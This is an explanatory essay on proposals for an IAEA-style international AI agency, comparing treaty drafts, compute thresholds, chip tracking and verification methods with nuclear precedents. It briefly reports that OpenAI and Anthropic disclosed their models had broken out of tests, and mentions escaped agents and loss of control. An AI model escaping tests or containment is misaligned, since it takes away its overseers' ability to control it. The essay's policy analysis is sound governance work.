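The proposed agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, set security levels, and restrict how widely developers deployed their models. The power to restrict deployment would exceed the IAEA's powers, since the IAEA can report a reactor but not limit its output.

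They wanted it to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits. They argued that the systems of 2023 posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies.

The post was an outline and left out most of what a treaty would need. It gave no figure for the threshold and didn't say who would join, what would happen to a developer that refused an inspection, or how to treat countries outside the agreement. It suggested that companies first adopt parts of the system voluntarily and that individual countries then require them. Both steps have partly happened. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, and the EU can demand access to their models.

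Two other proposals give more detail. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and other countries able to make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency to oversee the training and running of AI. The chips would report to their operator and the agency how much computation they had done. Member states would write agreed limits on computation into national law, give each other technical help, and use export controls to keep the best hardware from non-members.

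*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states report how much advanced hardware they have and where it is. The reporting system would have to let others verify those declarations and detect secret sites, a need that Iraq's hidden nuclear programme made clear. But the draft doesn't settle one of the hardest questions, visits by independent investigators. It only commits governments to negotiate on them "in good faith".

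*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that its proposed agency first check compliance remotely, using cryptographic methods, and that states might later let auditors into their data centres to run tests.

### A treaty to stop training

The most detailed draft by far, and the most restrictive, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

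The draft would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller runs would not. People could keep using existing models but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

These limits are far below the frontier. The EU's upper tier of duties starts at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the treaty would ban training. The American developer's model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be at 36 times that level, and DeepSeek's R1 would be at four times. By MIRI's count, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025.

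The draft controls training by controlling chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a facility that inspectors could visit. Each state would have 120 days to register all such clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days.

A short calculation explains the choice of 16. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If developers used half of that capacity, 16 chips would reach the lower threshold in

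10^22 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^5 seconds,

or about a week. They would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Somebody with a small, unregistered cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but would need a lot of patience to break the ban.

Limits on compute would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, after four years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 81 times as much today, or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the compute used to train the American developer's model. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the treaty would fail without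 this ban.

### Who would run MIRI's treaty

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body under a director general would do the daily work. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it began. The technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. The IAEA has no equivalent to these powers to license and halt training.

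The Council could also send inspectors to a suspected secret site, and the host country would have to let them in within 24 hours. The draft bases these "challenge inspections" on the Chemical Weapons Convention and allows up to 20 a year in each country. It would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which nuclear safeguards don't do.

A serious weakness of the treaty is that the Council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. IAEA governors have no such veto. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments' intelligence agencies to watch each other anyway. Inspectors could still visit registered data centres, but if the United States suspected a secret one in China, the treaty would give it no sure way to send inspectors inside.

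Penalties would begin with extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware, and sanctions. If these fail, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The Council would review each action, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and could also face Protective Actions.

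The drafters make this threat explicit to deter cheating, and they point to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. They cite precedents to show that states can do such things, not that it works. A promise not to retaliate would also be very hard to keep if one nuclear-armed state bombed another's data centre.

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign their draft, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also list its drawbacks, such as giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and creating powers that a repressive government could abuse. Whether those drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how likely one thinks it is that superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten might accept a draft that would seem absurd at one in a million.

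OpenAI's leaders took the opposite view in 2023. They wanted an agency to supervise the development of superintelligence, because they thought stopping it would require something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might fail.

### The designs compared

| Design | Trigger | Members | Inspection rights | Penalty | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and NPT | Possession of nuclear material | Nearly all states; five may keep nuclear weapons | Declared material and sites; more under the Additional Protocol | Loss of assistance and membership rights; referral to the Security Council | Inspection only where they agree to it |
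| OpenAI | Unspecified level of capability or compute | Unspecified | Inspections, audits and safety tests | Limits on deployment; nothing specified for refusal | Unspecified |
| Ho and colleagues' governance organisation | Advanced models that pose global risks | Ideally all states, above all those with frontier developers | From self-reporting to inspection of data centres | Possible loss of access to AI or computing power | Possible bans on importing their AI |
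| Trager and colleagues' IAIO | Civilian AI that the agreed standards cover | States that adopt the scheme | Checks on a country's regulation, not on each company | Loss of certificate, then trade restrictions | Same trade restrictions |
| MIRI's treaty | Approval above 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | Led by the United States and China, open to all | Registered chip clusters; suspected sites if the Council agrees | From extra monitoring to military action | No AI chips; possible military action |

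The differences between these proposals matter most when a politician endorses an "IAEA for AI" in general terms. A government could support Trager and colleagues' IAIO without letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory, whereas MIRI's draft would require that government to close down frontier development.

### Who supports an agency in 2026

Calls for international control of AI multiplied in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of tests. Few of the people calling for it said what kind of body they wanted.

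In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that governments have managed global dangers before, "from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases", and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention that MIRI borrowed from. International bodies have very different powers in the two areas they cite. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, while the World Health Organization mostly depends on governments to report outbreaks and let its experts in. The OPCW has stronger formal rights, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

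A candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general also made the nuclear comparison that month, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A secretary-general can propose an agency and bring governments together to discuss it, but only states can create one and give it powers. A few days later, about 20 countries called for a global oversight body.

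Others want states to agree on prohibitions, or "red lines", first. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, who now holds Robinson's former UN post, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI. A week later, he wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). A red line might forbid anyone to build an AI that copies itself without permission. Such a rule would not create an institution to enforce it, so states would still need some way to find out who had broken it.

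Bengio has supported several of these ideas. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which already does part of the work of a scientific commission, and he helped write the 2023 survey of possible institutions. In September 2025 he, Robinson and Üzümcü signed a call for governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments are about to miss.

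In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. They did not call for an immediate halt, only for the means to slow down, which any inspecting or licensing body would need.

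Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both asked for oversight at the UN that September. Their companies stand to gain from it as well as lose. A limit that applied to everyone would let a leading laboratory slow down without falling behind, and might also make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

In November, Amodei set out a plan for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would let the government block risky training and make a laboratory wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. MIRI's draft treaty contains similar licensing powers, but Amodei would give them to a national government. He opposes a general pause, and under his plan laboratories would keep building larger models, but more slowly. MIRI's treaty would ban even new models the size of R1.

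## Could AI be inspected as nuclear material is?

Inspectors could count AI chips much as they count plutonium, because advanced chips are physical, scarce and made by very few companies. They could not keep track of a trained model that way, since anyone who has the file can copy it. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder than counting them, and most of the tools for checking this are still designs or prototypes.

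### Uranium, chips and weights

Training a model takes chips, electricity, data, algorithms and skilled people, and produces a file of weights. Of these, only the chips are much like nuclear material.

| | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | AI chips | A model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Takes a large enrichment or reprocessing plant to make | Few factories can make the best ones | None, once somebody publishes them |
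| Detection | Gives off radiation and leaves traces on surfaces | Large clusters use a lot of power and give off heat | Nothing to detect from outside |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible without a chip factory | Quick and almost free |
| Civilian use | Limited; most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium | Nearly all use is civilian | The same file can help a hospital or a hacker |
| Usual owner | States and closely licensed companies | Private companies | Private companies, which keep them secret |

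The biggest difficulty for AI inspectors is that AI chips have many civilian uses. A country with undeclared highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 has few innocent explanations for it, so possession alone is a warning. A company with 25,000 AI chips may be running a chatbot, forecasting the weather or training a model that breaks an agreement, so an inspector has to check how the company uses them.

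Nuclear inspectors also have instruments that can settle disputes. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the two looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. No instrument can yet distinguish an AI model that would help a terrorist from one that would refuse. Researchers are studying how neural networks reach their answers, but according to the paper, their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

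The IAEA's 8 kg benchmark for plutonium has also stayed the same for decades, whereas the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling.

### Why proposals focus on chips

Algorithms and data are as easy to copy as weights, and electricity has many other uses. That leaves chips as the input outsiders can most easily count, and their supply chain is narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory.

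An agency could therefore record nearly every new AI chip by watching a small number of factories. Nuclear inspectors have no such advantage with uranium ore, which is found in many countries.

The supply chain may not stay so narrow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up such investment. If several countries could make advanced chips independently, an agency would need all of them to open their factories to inspectors.

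### How many chips a frontier run needs

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days, which is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, one chip does

(4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, therefore needs

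10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW) and the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. On these figures, the run would use about 32 MW but only 0.16% of the chips. The next table shows the same calculation for thresholds in laws and proposed treaties.

| Training compute | Where this threshold appears | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Could outsiders find the site? |
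|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in MIRI's draft treaty | 320 | 0.3 MW | Very unlikely; it resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 10^25 | Upper tier of the EU's AI Act | 3,200 | 3 MW | Difficult |
| 10^26 | California and New York | 32,000 | 32 MW | Probably, unless somebody hides it |
| 10^27 | Ban in *Keep the Future Human* | 320,000 | 320 MW | Very probably |

The last column depends on Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of about 10 MW. Sites above it have distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 chips can have the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The threshold comes from one study, in which a computer program found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the study didn't include sites that somebody was trying to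 hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

The 10^26 run is not far above the line. Many developers now train at lower precision, which is faster. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, the run would need only 13,000 chips. At the original speed, a developer with 10,000 chips could finish in about nine and a half months.

Ownership records narrow the search, since Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for 31 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, though the chips presumably belong to many owners.

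### How a compute threshold weakens

Better algorithms would soon shrink this training run below the detectable size. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 10,700 next year and 3,600 the year after. Newer chips also do more work per megawatt. An agency could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then have to find much smaller sites.

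Developers can also spread a run over several sites. If ten data centres shared the work equally, each would need 3,200 chips and about 3 MW. The sites have to exchange results during training, which used to require very fast connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the run in the example. Nobody knows yet whether the technique will work as well for frontier models.

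A threshold for training also leaves out heavy computation done after training. Inspectors might try to count everything the chips do, but that total would include the enormous amount of computation a popular chatbot uses to answer its customers, which nobody proposes to ban.

Training a model is becoming harder to distinguish from running it for customers. In tests with cooperative cloud companies, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But during reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

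### Methods and their readiness

An inspectorate would have to track new chips into monitored sites, check how the chips there are being used, and look for undeclared chips. The readiness ratings below mostly follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The rating for whistleblowers comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND.

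| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Near-term | Misses older chips that owners don't declare |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term, using software | Shows nothing about how the owner uses the chip |
| Data centre inspection | How many chips a site has | Available now | Needs many inspectors, who can't watch all the time |
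| On-chip reporting | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research | The chip's owner may tamper with it |
| Checks on declared training runs | Whether a run happened as the developer described | Needs research | Can't reveal an undeclared run alone |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Available now | Misses small or well-hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Available now | Somebody has to be willing to talk |

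A chip register works like the IAEA's accounts for plutonium. Each chip gets a serial number, and its owners report every sale, move and disposal until it is destroyed. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips because they expect secret data centres to be hard to find. A register is most useful if it starts early, since inspectors have to look for every chip sold before it begins.

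Chips could also help to confirm the register's entries. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Frankfurt within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km and can't be in Moscow or Dubai. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States use such checks to enforce its export controls, which would also test the checks for a future treaty.

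Inspecting data centres needs no new technology. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, and the number has certainly grown since. The IAEA already applies safeguards at roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations, so the task is not unreasonably large. Including sites down to 0.1 MW would raise the estimate to between 10,000 and 30,000.

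On-chip reporting would let inspectors see how much computing had taken place between visits. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia's engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could falsify the figures. A more secure design puts a second processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years before enough chips have them. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

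Like the IAEA's seals, these devices only have to show that somebody has tampered with them, not prevent it. A well-equipped state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing the same to thousands without leaving signs for an inspector to find would be much harder.

### Checking a declared run

Counting chips and operations doesn't show what a developer trained. To check this, researchers propose that the developer save a copy of the model at regular points during training, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector would then pick some stretches of the training at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and check that each ends at the next saved copy.

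Suppose the developer has saved 1,000 stretches and falsified 50 of them. If the inspector reruns 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is about

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

Rerunning 5% of a 10^26 FLOP training run takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to train R1. The inspectorate would therefore need a large data centre of its own. Researchers have also not yet produced a version of the method that is both secure and efficient.

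A developer could pass this test and still hide another run. Inspectors would therefore use power meters and similar sensors to compare all the declared work with what the chips could have done. If 32,000 chips ran at full load for 90 days and the developer declared 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP would be unaccounted for, enough to train a model well into the EU's upper tier.

Adding up compute has the same flaw as accounting for plutonium at a large plant, because a small percentage error in a large total can hide a significant amount. If inspectors can estimate a total of 10^26 FLOP only to within 10%, they could be off by 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold.

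### People as a source

A site with tens of thousands of chips needs engineers, electricians and guards, any of whom could disclose what happens there. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the simplest methods to set up, but say that nobody knows how well these would work against a loyal team. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

The history of biological weapons supports both parts of that judgement. The 1972 convention banning them has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that the Soviet Union broke it with a secret weapons programme, which other countries learned about from defectors. The most important defectors left in 1989 and 1992, long after the programme had begun and far too late to prevent the violation.

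Baker and colleagues recommend using several methods together. They describe six layers: security features on chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, power and similar sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and worked independently, the combined chance would be

1 − 0.5^3 ≈ 88%.

At present the technical layers would add much less than this. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until research makes substantial progress.

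### How long inspectors have

The time a state needs to turn nuclear material into a bomb depends mostly on physics and engineering, so the IAEA can base its inspection schedule on the same estimate for decades. The equivalent time for AI may shrink every year.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop training better models but keep buying chips. If the trailing country cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years, it has so much more computing power that the same secret effort takes 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring.

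In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan assumed how much each country values winning and safety, so the dates are only illustrations. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests that a treaty should limit the growth of chip stocks as well as their use, or plan for stricter inspections every year.

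### Grossi, Kozyulin and Chatham House

In July 2026, a Russian news agency reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, opposed global control of AI (RIA Novosti, *Гендиректор МАГАТЭ Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ*). His own words were milder than the headline. He said he was "not a big supporter" of what some people call AI governance, because algorithms are so complex that nobody could cover what happens in Russia, China and the United States. He questioned how anyone could govern all of that together.

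Grossi then called for a practical approach based on some common criteria. He wanted officials to work with the leading companies to get minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. He therefore doubts that one body could govern all of AI, which few serious proposals call for, but he does not oppose all outside checks.

The Rosatom comparison has a weakness, because the Russian government owns Rosatom, while Anthropic and OpenAI are private. Grossi also had a reason to be tactful. He was a candidate for UN secretary-general, as *Rafael Grossi* (Idiart, 2026) reported the following month. Any permanent member of the Security Council, including the United States, can veto a candidate.

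Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, is more pessimistic. In Kondratyeva (2026), *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, he says a comprehensive ban would be "practically impossible" to verify from a technical standpoint, because advanced work may be secret, AI has huge numbers of users, and the technology spreads quickly into other systems, many of which have both civilian and military uses.

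He is right about the use of AI and about published weights, because no inspectorate could check every laptop that runs an open-weight model. But his argument is weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips and which only a few organisations can afford. Such a limit would mainly gain time, because algorithms keep improving.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, published a similar critique in 2023, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The critique is convincing if the nuclear model means treating AI itself as a controlled substance. The chip proposals of the past two years partly answer that objection, since they focus on the one part of AI that behaves like a substance. But a country could comply with every limit on chips and still release an AI model that helps people make weapons, so somebody would also have to test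 the models.

### Secrets and abuse of power

Companies fear that inspectors will leak or steal their models, and governments have the same fear about military work. An inspector can count chips without seeing any code, but rerunning part of a training run requires the data and the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the rerun on a secure cluster that both sides have examined, and releasing only the result. The IAEA also handles commercial secrets, but a stolen reactor design is much less useful to a thief than a stolen model, which can be used immediately.

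*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. States would have to decide how much secrecy to give up, and they may accept less intrusion for a reporting rule than for a ban.

Inspection tools could also be used to control other countries. If a chip stops working unless a foreign authority renews its licence, that authority can disable the chips a country's hospitals use as well as those in its laboratories. The IAEA can't shut down a reactor remotely, and few governments that import chips would accept that power over their data centres. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would reduce the danger, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which studies how to check limits on research itself, warns that verification methods could serve harmful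 ends and that publishing them could help people evade the rules.

For these reasons, it may be better to start with the less powerful tools. A register and a location check let other countries see where chips are without letting anyone turn them off.

### What went wrong in Iraq and North Korea

Critics also point out that nuclear inspection, despite its physical advantages, failed in Iraq and North Korea. The two failures had different causes, and an AI agency could repeat either.

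Nuclear inspectors in Iraq saw only what the government had declared and didn't know about its secret programme. One of the programme's methods, which separated uranium with large electromagnets, dated from the Second World War. Most countries had abandoned it as inefficient, so hardly anyone was looking for it. A defector helped to reveal it in 1991. An AI inspectorate that looked only for huge, centralised training runs could similarly miss a developer that used an unfashionable method.

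Inspectors in North Korea did find the problem, within a year of starting work in 1992. Governments then negotiated a deal, but it collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. Better instruments would not have prevented the 2006 nuclear test, because the other governments had the evidence but could not agree on an effective response.

Inspectors can also lose access when they are most needed. In September 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's General Conference that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran. They had made no on-site checks in the country for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station in June (Anadolu Agency, *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*).

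Defenders of safeguards can fairly reply that cheating in secret is slower and more expensive. After the agency demanded its special inspection in 1993, the world had 13 years to respond before North Korea's first test, though it used them badly. In Gan's example, a government has at most a year to respond to a secret AI project. The members of an AI agency would have little time to negotiate penalties after someone cheated, so they would need to agree on them beforehand.

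### Other bodies to copy

The IAEA is one model for international checking, and it suits only some of AI's risks. Other bodies check governments, money flows, factories or scientific evidence.

| Precedent | What it checks | What happens after a failure | AI risk it would suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material and sites | Report to the Security Council | Secret or oversized training runs |
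| Aviation and shipping audits | Whether a government enforces safety rules | Other countries may keep out its aircraft or detain its ships | Escaped agents and other accidents under a lax regulator |
| Financial blacklists | Laws and enforcement against money laundering | Banks become wary of the country | Countries that shelter smuggled chips or undeclared data centres |
| Chemical weapons inspections | Declared weapons and private chemical plants | Loss of rights, or referral to the UN | AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons |
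| Climate science panel | Published research | Nothing; it has no powers over states | Disputed risks, such as loss of control |

Auditing governments is the least intrusive way to deal with accidents, because no foreign inspector would need to see a model. The auditor would check whether a country requires developers to report escaped agents, whether developers comply, and whether anyone reads the reports. Shipping offers a useful example of a second check. A port can inspect a foreign ship itself instead of trusting the country whose flag it flies, and a government could similarly test a foreign model before allowing it on the market.

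Countries can be blacklisted without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks respond because dealing with those countries becomes risky and expensive. A similar list could discourage a small state from becoming a haven for smuggled chips. Like the trade bans in Trager and colleagues' plan, it would have little effect on the United States.

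The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, routinely inspects private factories, so the fact that governments don't own AI technology need not rule out an AI agency. The chemical weapons convention also deals sensibly with dual use, since it bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose and lets industry make them for peaceful ones. The OPCW has confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that its members declared, but UN and OPCW investigators found that Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after joining the convention.

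An agreement against weapons made with AI could focus on laboratories, where the planned substance has to be made. The OPCW's advisers are already looking at this stage, in a report that covers AI tools that plan chemical synthesis, laboratories that customers operate remotely, and ways to detect misuse (OPCW, 2026). Checks on laboratories and their suppliers would work even if the model had open weights.

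A science panel suits questions on which governments don't yet agree, such as how likely developers are to lose control of an advanced model. It can't stop anyone from training such a model. But states rarely accept inspectors for a danger they don't believe in, so a panel's findings could determine whether they ever agree to more intrusive checks.
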